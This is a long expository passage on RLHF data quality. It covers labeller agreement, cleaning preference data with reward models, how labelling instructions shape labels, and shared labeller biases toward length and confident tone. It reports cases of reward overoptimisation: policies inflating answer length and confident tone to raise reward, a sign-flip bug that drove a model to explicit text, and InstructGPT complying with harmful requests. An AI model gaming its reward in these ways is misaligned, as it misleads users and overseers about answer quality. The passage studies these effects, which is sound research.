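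Majority votes are more useful in a test set. If single labels are right 83% of the time, a flawless reward model would score only 83% on them, and small differences between good models would be hard to see. With majority votes, the same model would score about 90%. Repeated labels also show how people divide on a question, which matters to researchers who want labellers to report their own views. But a vote makes any preference that most labellers share look more certain.

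### Training on easy and hard comparisons

Agreement also depends on the comparison itself. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) looked at comparisons from the OpenAI summarisation data that more than one person had judged. The 22 labels for one pair of summaries split 11 to 11, while all 22 labels for another pair favoured the same summary.

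Researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement levels in the full dataset, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model with 13 billion parameters on each set and tested each model on 1,267 other comparisons. The set that matched the full dataset's spread produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced clearly the least accurate.

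The poor result for low agreement fits the formula. When people split evenly, the true score gap is zero and each label is random. Unanimous comparisons give a clear signal, but Gooding and Mansoor argue that many of them are easy because one summary is so much worse that a model can tell the two apart by superficial features.

The test labels came from the same labellers, so this test has the same weakness as the filtering experiments. The researchers also used an outside standard, a set of news summaries that experts had rated on four qualities. The table gives rank correlations between the reward models' scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each average is the simple mean of the four correlations.

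| Trained on | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

By the experts' standard, the set with a spread of agreement levels did no better on average than the high-agreement set, and the random sample did better than both. The differences on single qualities are hard to trust. The spread and the random sample should have contained a similar mix of agreement levels, yet their correlations for factual consistency were 0.35 and 0.69, so a gap of that size may have nothing to do with agreement. The low-agreement set's poor result is more reliable, because it did worst on all four qualities.

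Gooding and Mansoor conclude that maximising agreement may not be the right aim when collecting comparisons. The same pool of labellers produced all four sets, so this conclusion applies to the choice of comparisons and doesn't show that a team should hire people who agree less. A team can therefore raise its agreement rate by sending out easier comparisons, and learn less from them.

### When reward models decide which labels are wrong

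The figures that favour cleaning are more dramatic. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) examined the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected for Anthropic's early assistants. They took eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, and counted how many agreed with each human label.

| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All comparisons |
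|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 8% | 7% |
| 1 to 3 | 14% | 31% | 19% |
| 4 to 7 | 37% | 39% | 37% |
| All 8 | 42% | 22% | 37% |

The team treated the top two rows, about a quarter of the data, as unreliable. This assumes that the reward models are better judges than the original labellers, which is the point in dispute. So they also had three people judge 160 of the comparisons and explain their choices. Unlike the original labellers, these three could answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

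The new judges' answers partly support the reward models. They agreed with an original label more often when more of the eight models did. When all eight models and most of the new judges rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. In one, a user who had mentioned board games as a date idea asked for other activities, and the original labeller chose the response that suggested board games again.

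When the new judges disagreed with each other, the researchers attributed the disagreement to mistakes in only 2% of comparisons. In 37% the judges noticed the same things but differed over how much they mattered, in 29% they used different criteria, and in 28% the question was a matter of taste, such as where to go on holiday. The sample was small, with only 40 comparisons in each of the four groups, but these shares suggest that low agreement among people is a poor guide to which labels are wrong.

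Yeh and colleagues used the findings to clean the data automatically. They reversed a label when all eight reward models disagreed with it. They deleted harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label, because both responses were often bad, and kept the rest. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the cleaned data by direct preference optimisation, which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers at least as good as those of one trained on the original data 77% of the time.

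This result is partly circular. At least some of the eight reward models were trained on comparisons labelled by other language models. The cleaning moved the data towards the reward models' preferences, and GPT-4o, another language model, then judged the result. It might well have preferred the new answers even if people didn't.

The accuracy figures are even weaker evidence. The original model correctly predicted 72% of the labels in its test set, and the new model predicted 83% in a different test set. Reversing 7% of the labels and deleting about 8% of the comparisons makes a test easier for any model that agrees with the eight. If the original model had agreed with them on every one of those comparisons, cleaning its test set in the same way would have raised its accuracy from 72% to 86% without any retraining.

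A safer use of the reward models, which Yeh and colleagues also suggest, is to ask labellers to recheck their choice when all the models score the other response higher. Labellers can then correct a mistake or keep their choice if they still prefer it.

### What human verification adds

A later project, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more people to clean its data. It gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets, many of them labelled by language models, and kept 26 million. Fewer than 20 annotators together checked 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total. The researchers trained a reward model, found the verified comparisons it got wrong, and collected similar ones. Language models labelled these using the human-verified examples as a guide. After eight rounds, reward models did most of the filtering.

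In a test on an early version of the data, the team measured how the average benchmark score changed over those eight rounds.

| Treatment of the added data | Score at the start | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, with rejected labels reversed and put back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

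Adding another 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve on the starting model, but about 290,000 cleaned ones were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues trained their own labellers for their summarisation work, while these comparisons came from more than 40 sources with different standards. That may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other. Such sources can differ systematically, and adding more comparisons doesn't remove those differences.

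Another experiment varied what the annotators had to work with.

| What annotators had | Gain over the starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 0.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

The same annotators labelled a different subset of the data under each condition, and reward models trained on these subsets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the annotators checked the data. The gain of 0.4 could therefore be due to the subset alone, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. The reward model improved when people could find out whether a claim was true or a program worked, but having them only look at the two responses achieved little.

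This is good evidence for checking facts but weak evidence for making people agree about taste, because annotators prioritised comparisons with an objective answer and little controversy, and discarded those they could not decide. Liu and colleagues also made the preliminary observation that reward models trained on directly opposed preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as formatting. The opposed preferences may have cancelled out, leaving formatting as the only consistent signal.

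Circularity is a problem here too. On objective questions, the full method matched the researchers' verified labels 93% of the time, compared with 81% for people without language-model tools. But annotators had used such tools to produce the verified labels, so methods that also used them had an advantage. The researchers acknowledge that language models or automatic procedures produced most of the benchmarks' own labels.

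The choice of benchmark can change which datasets look good. The team trained a separate reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. One dataset held about 100,000 votes by visitors to LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots. The model trained on it predicted real people's preferences best, with 69.4% accuracy. But its average over all seven benchmarks was 61.7, compared with 69.4 for the dataset with the highest average, so a researcher choosing data by average score would have rejected it.

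Two checks with people make the overall result more credible. On a private test set, the best reward model tested agreed with human judgements 81% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o. People also agreed with 86% of the labels the automatic filter kept and 92% of its reversals, so the filter does seem to find real errors. When older reward models did the filtering, the figures were about 70% and 60%. But neither check compared reward models trained on cleaned and uncleaned data, and the benchmark gains may overstate the improvement people would notice.

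### Predicting people the reward model has not seen

Researchers can avoid some of this circularity by testing a reward model on labellers whose labels weren't used to train it. When Ouyang and colleagues did this with five groups of InstructGPT labellers, accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points on the groups left out. Accuracy on those groups was about 70%, close to the 73% agreement between two screened labellers, so the reward model predicted a new labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller would.

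The model did only slightly worse on labellers it wasn't trained on, which fits better with disagreement caused by random mistakes and close calls than by lasting personal preferences. If lasting preferences had caused much of the disagreement, the model should have done noticeably worse on new labellers, unless the groups contained similar mixtures of people.

Holding out labellers protects against overfitting to individuals, but the test can't detect a preference shared by all five groups, because a model that has learned that preference predicts the held-out labellers' choices better. Only a judge from outside the pool can show whether the labellers as a whole want something different from the researchers, or from the model's users.

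### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these projects varied agreement alone and then tested the result against an independent standard. A team could do so by randomly assigning labellers to two groups and giving both the same comparisons. One group would get brief instructions, and the other would get feedback until its agreement with the researchers rose. To make the test fair, the team would spend as much on extra labels from the first group as it spent on feedback for the second.

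Two artificial datasets would make the results easier to interpret. The researchers would make two copies of the high-agreement labels and flip 10% of the labels in each. In one copy they would choose the flips at random. In the other they would flip labels only in favour of the output with a chosen feature, such as greater length. Both copies would contain the same number of errors, so any difference between the reward models trained on them would come from the pattern of the errors.

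The team would need to train several reward models on each dataset, because many of the gains from cleaning are only a few points, and a single training run can't distinguish a gain that small from luck. Stiennon and colleagues found that data order and random starting values affected their results, and trained between three and ten copies before choosing one.

The test labels should come from people who had no part in the training data, and should not be selected using a reward model. If the labellers stand in for researchers, the researchers should judge the test comparisons themselves, while if they represent users, a fresh sample of users should do it. Suppose two reward models choose differently on 20% of comparisons and their true accuracy differs by 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,900 test comparisons, far more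 than the few hundred they usually label.

Finally, the team would train a policy against each reward model and have the same independent people judge its outputs. Accuracy on a fixed test set is not enough, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Ibarz and colleagues found that the predicted reward sometimes rose while the real game score fell, especially when the labels were noisy. If the mathematics carries over to language models, adding more labels should bring results from the randomly flipped dataset up to those from the clean one. The dataset with one-sided errors should still give worse results, and its policy should produce more of the favoured feature as training continues.

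## How much do the instructions change the labels?

A preference that most labellers share may be their own, or it may come from the instructions they all read. If it comes from the instructions, hiring more careful labellers strengthens the preference, because they follow the text more closely. Researchers have published enough of their instructions to show how much these differ and how much they leave out. Experiments that change only the wording are rarer, and most of them concern other kinds of labelling.

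### What researchers write down

Stiennon and colleagues wrote separate instructions for comparing summaries and for scoring them. For comparisons, they listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose (serving the same purpose as the post), conciseness and style. For scores, they described three of the points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Score of 1 | Score of 4 | Score of 7 |
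|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Impossible to understand | Mistakes or confusing phrasing make it a bit hard to follow | Perfectly clear |
| Accuracy | Completely wrong or made up | At least one substantial statement that the post lacks or contradicts | No incorrect statements or misleading implications |
| Coverage | Nothing relevant to the post | Lacks at least one important piece of information | Covers everything important |
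| Overall | Terrible | Okay, but could be much better | Excellent |

The researchers added a rule that a summary could score at most 5 if it contained any detail, however small, that was not in the post. But they used the scores only to evaluate models, and trained the reward model on the comparisons. In those comparisons, accuracy was just the third of six qualities, and labellers decided for themselves how much an invented detail should count.

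The researchers changed the scoring instructions for news articles. The human-written news summaries had started out as bullet points, and the researchers did not want labellers to penalise them for reading like a list. They asked labellers to put less emphasis on smooth sentences and on matching the article's purpose. This presumably raised the scores of the human-written summaries, which were the standard of comparison for the models. The change was reasonable, but it shows that a model's measured quality depends partly on the labelling instructions, which readers of the results seldom see.

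Ouyang and colleagues' instructions had to cover almost any request a customer might make. The version they published, from InstructGPT's final evaluation, defines three broad aims and gives examples of each. Helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. Truthful output contains no made-up information and corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should say that she didn't, rather than that the reason is unclear. Harmless output treats people with respect, avoids violent or sexual content that nobody requested, and gives no bad real-world advice.

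Helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness can conflict, so the researchers told labellers how to choose between them. For most tasks, labellers should rank the more truthful and harmless output higher. They should favour the more helpful output only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and doesn't concern a high-stakes subject such as loans, therapy, medicine or law. For borderline cases, the researchers suggested that labellers ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

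### What the text leaves open

The exception depends on the words "much" and "slightly", which the printed instructions don't define. The instructions end by asking labellers to use their best judgement.

A list of qualities in order of importance leaves similar gaps. Stiennon and colleagues print a randomly chosen comparison of two summaries of a post by a Reddit user whose dogs have fleas. Only one product, Comfortis, has worked, but the user worries that it may harm the dogs. Summary A mentions the wish not to harm the dogs but wrongly includes Comfortis among the products that fleas are resisting. Summary B mentions the request for information about Comfortis but wrongly states that nothing has worked. Both capture part of the essence and contain an error, so the order of the list does not determine which is better.

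Researchers fill these gaps with examples, answers to questions and feedback. Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers an example comparison, several summaries that the researchers had scored and explained, and a table of Reddit slang. They also answered questions that had come up in an early trial. One concerned the accuracy score of 6, which is hard to use because any unsupported detail limits the score to 5 and a faultless summary gets 7. After that, labellers learned from feedback and the chat room. Ziegler and colleagues gave labellers about 50 example comparisons for the fiction tasks, and note that their written instructions therefore "do not completely define the task".

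Instructions also contain mistakes. For a test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rate how plausibly each output continued a text. The instructions introduce a scale from 0 to 2 but define scores from 1 to 7, and a later example treats 2 as plausible, although it is near the bottom of the longer scale. Labellers could have cleared this up by asking in the chat room, but someone who later reused only the printed text might collect quite different ratings.

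This makes it hard to trace a label back to a particular instruction. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labellers usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it with each label. Researchers could then see whether two people who disagreed had applied different rules or had read the same rule differently. If they later changed a rule, they would also know which labels to collect again. Reporting the guideline takes extra time, and a labeller who chose on instinct may pick one afterwards to justify the choice.

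### The same pair of answers under two sets of instructions

InstructGPT's training instructions put helpfulness first, and only the final evaluation used the rule about truthfulness and harmlessness. Using that rule in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which Ouyang and colleagues left to future work. They thought developers might need to adjust refusals for each application because the risks differ. They also worried that a model trained to refuse some requests would refuse innocent ones too.

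This change can reverse a label, as an invented example shows. A user asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A gives a full plan with a draft letter, but claims that every landlord must return a deposit within 30 days, which is false in many places. Answer B only says, correctly, that deadlines depend on local law and suggests asking a tenants' advice service.

When the instructions put helpfulness first, a labeller should choose A. Under the evaluation rule, the labeller should choose B, because A could win only through the exception for much more helpful answers, which does not cover legal advice. If the user had asked for help planning a picnic, and A's only error had been the park's closing time, the exception could apply, and the labeller would then choose A under both sets of instructions.

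Suppose 80% of labellers choose the answer that their instructions favour and the rest choose the other. A reward model trained on their labels would learn these score gaps:

| Instructions behind the labels | Labellers who choose A | Score gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness first | 80% | +1.39 |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness first | 20% | −1.39 |
| Half the labels from each | 50% | 0 |

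The case in the last row can arise when researchers revise their instructions during a project and keep the old labels. The reward model then learns to score the two answers as equally good, which neither set of instructions implies.

Agreement rates might barely register such a reversal. About 7% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model involved sensitive content. Suppose that the change of priorities reversed the right answer on all of these and on nothing else, and that labellers who share instructions agree on 73% of comparisons. Labellers with different instructions would then agree on

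0.93 × 73% + 0.07 × 27% = 69.8%

Agreement would fall by only about three points, although the two groups wanted opposite answers to every sensitive request. Conflicts between helpfulness and truthfulness could affect many more prompts.

The finished model behaved as one would expect from the training instructions. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps its greatest limitation is that it usually does what the user asks, even when this could cause harm. When they explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The ranking of the three aims may explain only part of this behaviour, because a model that follows instructions better will also follow harmful ones better. They did not train a second model with the priorities reversed for comparison.

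### Rules and questions that affected the results

The same paper reports that InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors and outcomes. The researchers suspect this came partly from an instruction to reward "epistemic humility", meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. Labellers may have favoured cautious answers even when the question had a fairly clear one, and the reward model would have learned this preference. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by removing the instruction.

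For a while the researchers also asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because labellers had to speculate about how someone would use the text. A toxic paragraph could cause harm in a chatbot but be useful for training a program that detects toxic language. Most prompts came from customers trying out models on a test page, so labellers had few clues about the eventual use.

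They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These were easier to answer consistently, and labellers could answer most of them from the text alone. But several of the problems were so rare in customers' prompts that the researchers could not find statistically significant differences between their models. They would have needed many more outputs to compare models on those problems.

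The most vivid case comes from Ziegler and colleagues' work on happy continuations of fiction. They told labellers to consider the mood of the characters, the narrator and the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. Then came the bug mentioned earlier, which reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, because the policy would also try to move away from natural language. But the bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so in effect the policy maximised

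−r(output) − β log[π(output) / π₀(output)]

The model was trained towards the lowest-scoring text that still read like normal English. It soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run. They suggest letting any labeller halt a run that has gone wrong, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line.

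Sad text would also have been a natural result of reversing a reward for happiness. A strict ban probably gave explicit text a lower score than sad text because labellers applied it more consistently than their ideas about mood. For example, suppose labellers choose a sad continuation 10% of the time and each of the three alternatives 30% of the time. The reward model then scores the sad one log(30/10) = 1.1 below the others. If they choose an explicit one 1% of the time and each alternative 33% of the time, the gap is log(33/1) = 3.5. The incident is good evidence that the reward model learned to penalise explicit text, but it doesn't show how much of the penalty came from the written rule, because some labellers would have avoided such text anyway.

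Instructions can also encourage labellers to take shortcuts. For the descriptive fiction task, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge both the quantity and the vividness of physical details. Longer text has room for more details, which may be why some labellers could pass the checks by picking the longest option. The summarisation tasks had no instruction about copying, which allowed another shortcut.

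### Experiments that changed the wording

None of these cases had a comparison group with different instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which measures chance-corrected agreement among more than two people.

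| Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement was 74%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would produce about 67%. Asking about criteria instead of feelings made no clear difference when people had only a short definition, and the detailed guidelines accounted for the whole gain. The groups without detailed guidelines also disagreed about much the same posts, so people who saw the definition seem to have relied on their own views.

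This is strong evidence that detailed rules can make people consistent. It doesn't show that people following the rules identified hate speech correctly, and the researchers trained no model on the labels. Agreement might also rise less on comparisons of language-model outputs, where both answers may satisfy every rule.

The form of a question can change the answers even when the rule stays the same. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule banned three features. Some participants answered whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any "yes" as a violation. Others saw the rule and judged whether the item broke it. In each setting, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 items under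 each condition.

Participants who judged directly whether an item broke the rule found fewer violations than those who reported its features. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, 38% of the items received significantly different labels under the two conditions. Part of the gap may arise because asking about several features creates more chances for error. If a person wrongly sees each absent feature 5% of the time, three questions produce a false violation 14% of the time. People may also be more reluctant to report a feature when doing so amounts to an accusation. To test whether a lack of context explained the gap, the researchers told some participants what setting the features were for, but the difference from direct judgements remained.

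The effect was weakest for online comments, the setting closest to judging a language model's output. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels, about as many as a test at the 5% level can produce by chance. The average difference across all comments was still significant, so the wording did affect the labels overall, but there is little evidence that it changed the labels of particular comments.

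Balagopalan and colleagues then trained a model on each set of labels. In all four settings, models trained on the answers about features found more violations than people who judged the rule directly did. The resulting loss of accuracy was at least as large as the losses from some problems that researchers watch closely, such as noisy labels or a small dataset. These models classified items as violations or not. They were not trained on comparisons, and nobody trained a policy against them.

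Examples can influence labellers as much as rules do. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which paid workers wrote questions after reading examples. On average, 73% of the examples in the instructions shared one word pattern, as did about 60% of the questions workers wrote. In one dataset about how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions.

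The tasks themselves might favour such phrases, so Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples. The dominant patterns became much less common. Models trained only on questions with the dominant pattern also did worse on questions without it. Smaller models scored an average of 55.9 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest, while larger models scored 54.5 and 50.

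Workers have more chance to imitate an example when writing a question than when choosing between two answers. The nearest equivalent in preference labelling would be example comparisons in which the longer answer nearly always wins, so that labellers learn to favour length. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a large, varied pool of examples, which would at least stop everyone from learning the same accidental pattern. More examples alone may not help, since the datasets in which workers exaggerated the pattern had relatively many of them.

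None of these experiments gave people two wordings of a preference comparison and then trained a reward model on each set of labels. Some recent work comes close. *AIR* (2025) compares ways of scoring answers by training models on the scores and testing those models on benchmarks. However, the scores came from language models, which may respond to wording differently from people. In the Skywork project, notes on the task seemed to help annotators a little, but differences between the datasets could explain most of that gain. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect labels and, through them, models.

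### Detailed rules or light ones

One argument for detailed rules is that they make labels more consistent. Another, made by Röttger and colleagues, is that written guidelines let other people see and challenge the standard that labellers apply. Disagreement also becomes easier to act on, because it means either that a labeller misapplied a rule or that the rule needs revising.

Writing such rules is expensive, and they never cover every case. In 2021 a whistleblower shared 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators, and even legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Labellers need time to learn long rules and look things up, so a project that pays for speed may benefit little from having them. If the researchers chose the wrong standard, detailed rules also spread their mistake to every labeller.

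Light instructions avoid some of these assumptions. Anthropic's team used such instructions to collect intuitions that were hard to put into words. But labellers then have to decide what the question means, and Coyne argues that small changes in phrasing can suggest quite different roles. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance whether they want one standard or many opinions, because labels that mix the two are hard to use for either purpose.

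Detailed rules can reduce the number of labels needed but limit the reward model's accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that labellers with light instructions are right 70% of the time and make only random mistakes. With detailed rules, they are right 90% of the time on most comparisons, but on a tenth of them the rule is wrong and labellers usually follow it. By the formula from the previous section, 1/(1 − 2e)², light instructions require 6.25 times as many labels as perfect labelling would, and detailed rules require 1.56 times as many where the rules are right. Light instructions therefore need four times as many labels on those comparisons. With enough labels from light instructions, however, the reward model could rank every comparison correctly, while detailed rules would limit it to 90%.

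This favours detailed rules for small projects and for questions that researchers understand well. It also makes light instructions look better than they are, since they work less well if most labellers share a preference that the researchers don't want.

### A trial that would decide between them

To test whether a short question or detailed rules produce better preference labels, researchers could randomly assign labellers to three groups that judge the same comparisons. One group would receive a short question asking for their own judgement. The other two would receive detailed rules that differ only in one sentence, which ranks helpfulness first in one version and truthfulness first in the other. Comparing the two detailed versions would show how much one sentence can change a reward model trained on the labels, and comparing each of them with the short question would show what the detail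 adds.

Labellers would have to learn the standard from the written instructions alone. If researchers answered questions freely in a chat room, they could pass on their own standard to the group with light instructions. They could instead answer every question by quoting the relevant instructions. They could also pay each group for the same number of hours, including reading time. About half of the comparisons should involve a conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness, since an average over ordinary prompts could hide the effect of the instructions.

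The trial would need many more labellers than most projects hire, because people judge differently. InstructGPT, for example, had about 40 in total. Suppose the share of conflicts in which a labeller picks the more truthful answer varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Researchers would then need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the groups, however many comparisons each person judged.

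The researchers could then train and test reward models and policies as in the experiment proposed in the previous section. If light instructions only add random error, the reward model trained on those labels should catch up with one of the others as labels accumulate. The researchers and people who have seen none of the instructions would separately judge the policies' outputs. The researchers might prefer the policy trained on labels made with detailed rules, while the other judges prefer a different one. The choice of instructions would then depend on whose judgement the model is supposed to follow.

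## Preferences that labellers share and researchers do not want

Labellers can share a preference that researchers did not ask for, such as one for answers that are longer, sound more confident or agree with the user. Labellers can see these features in a moment, but checking whether an answer is true may take minutes. When two answers seem about equally good, people tend to choose by what they can see, and many notice the same feature. A reward model can then learn to score that feature highly, and training can make it far more common than any labeller would want.

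### Why agreement rates miss them

A shared habit can raise agreement rates even when it only affects close calls, as in the earlier example of copied sentences. Suppose that 60 of 100 comparisons have a clearly better answer, which everyone picks, and that the better answer is the longer one in half of them. In the other 40, the answers are too close to call, and people pick the longer one 70% of the time.

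Two people then agree on about 83 of the 100, compared with 80 if they had guessed on the close ones. The agreement rate is the same if one of them is a researcher with the same lean. To look for the lean, a team would have to count how often the longer answer wins. Here it wins 58 times in 100, but this would not prove a bias, because longer answers are sometimes better.

A general impression of an answer can also affect judgements about its details. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid people to mark specific kinds of error in language models' answers. As an attention check, they sometimes swapped in an answer to a different prompt. People rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time. But they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in it, although the swap doesn't make an answer less true. The researchers suspect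 that people quickly form an opinion of the whole answer, which then influences each specific judgement. If several labellers form the same first impression, they may agree about errors that none of them has checked.

### How much of the improvement was length

Stiennon and colleagues achieved close agreement between labellers and researchers, but their policies still learned to write longer summaries. The team had tried to limit this by using only Reddit posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Within that range, a longer summary can include another fact, and labellers liked the extra coverage.

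To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the labellers' choices. It can be written as

log[p / (1 − p)] = a₁ − a₂ + c × log(length₁ / length₂)

where p is the probability that labellers prefer a summary from policy 1 to one from policy 2, a₁ and a₂ measure how much labellers like each policy's summaries at equal length, and c measures how much they reward length. Setting the last term to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of the same length.

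For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between training on feedback and supervised training, so most of the improvement remained. After adjusting for length, the rate at which labellers preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones fell by about five points, to about 65%. The adjustment may even remove too much, since some summaries are longer because they include the writer's question, which makes them better.

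Length affected scores more for news. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary 5.54, but the three sentences were about 50% longer. The researchers estimated that the three sentences would score 5.68 if the lengths were equal, so length accounts for about 80% of the difference.

The reward model also favoured longer summaries more than people did. The researchers had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited versions. Across all edits, people preferred the edited version 84% of the time and the reward model 83%. When the edit shortened the summary, these rates fell to 76% and 63%.

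### From a slight lean to a strong habit

Training a policy against the reward model can exaggerate the lean much further. Suppose the original model writes a short and a long version of each answer equally often, and the two are equally good. The table applies the formula from the earlier example about comforting a bereaved user, where β is the strength of the penalty.

| Labellers who pick the long answer | Long answers with β = 0.12 | Long answers with β = 0.04 |
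|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 73% |
| 55.7% | 87% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Training moves towards these limits but usually stops before reaching them. However, a real policy is not restricted to two lengths, so it can write answers longer than most of those the labellers compared.

The middle row uses figures from an experiment in *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with human comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser. Labellers had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the comparisons. With the penalty set to 0.04, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 during training.

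The researchers then measured how much of the increase in reward came from length. They grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared the scores of the original and the trained model within each group. The gains within groups made up only 2% of the total, which leaves 98% for the shift to longer answers. But the two models' answers hardly overlapped in length, so this estimate relies on a few unusual answers. In a second run with the penalty at 0.12, which kept the lengths closer together, gains within groups made up 15%, so length still accounted for most of the increase.

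In the same analysis of two datasets without paid labels, length accounted for a little under half of the gain with preferences derived from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and for nearly three quarters with preferences generated by a language model. The share for WebGPT was larger than both.

The labellers' preference for longer answers, though less than six points, could dominate the reward model's predictions because the model learned little else. It predicted only 61.5% of the WebGPT labels correctly, and its confidence was low for most comparisons. When its confidence was high, it usually favoured the longer answer, whether or not the labeller had. A preference for length is easier to learn than the qualities that make an answer good, because those qualities vary from question to question.

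Heavy optimisation can produce outputs that even the labellers dislike. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, but less as optimisation continued, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The experiment did not isolate length or any other single feature, but it shows why a slight preference among labellers is not enough to defend a policy's habit.

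### Confident tone

Labellers may prefer a confident answer because it is better or because they don't notice its mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Hosking and colleagues instructed several language models to respond either in an uncertain, defensive way or authoritatively and persuasively. Paid labellers saw the answers but not the instructions. One group marked errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table covers only tone and leaves out answers that refused the request.

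| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to labellers | According to researchers | Labellers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Labellers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most.

The researchers' own rates are imprecise. They seem to come from 50 to 60 answers for each tone, so the 12-point gap between uncertain and authoritative answers has a standard error of about 7 points. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But if tone had no effect on how many errors labellers noticed, authoritative answers would have to contain about a third as many errors as uncertain ones, and the researchers found more errors in the authoritative answers. This may be because uncertain answers tended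 to be shorter and make fewer claims.

Labellers also gave higher overall ratings to answers that sounded more assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. In a separate experiment, factual errors lowered people's overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would penalise mistakes less than refusals.

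The evidence that training makes models sound more confident is weaker than the evidence that it makes their responses longer. At the same rated quality, Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's models. Hosking and colleagues call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

### Flattery

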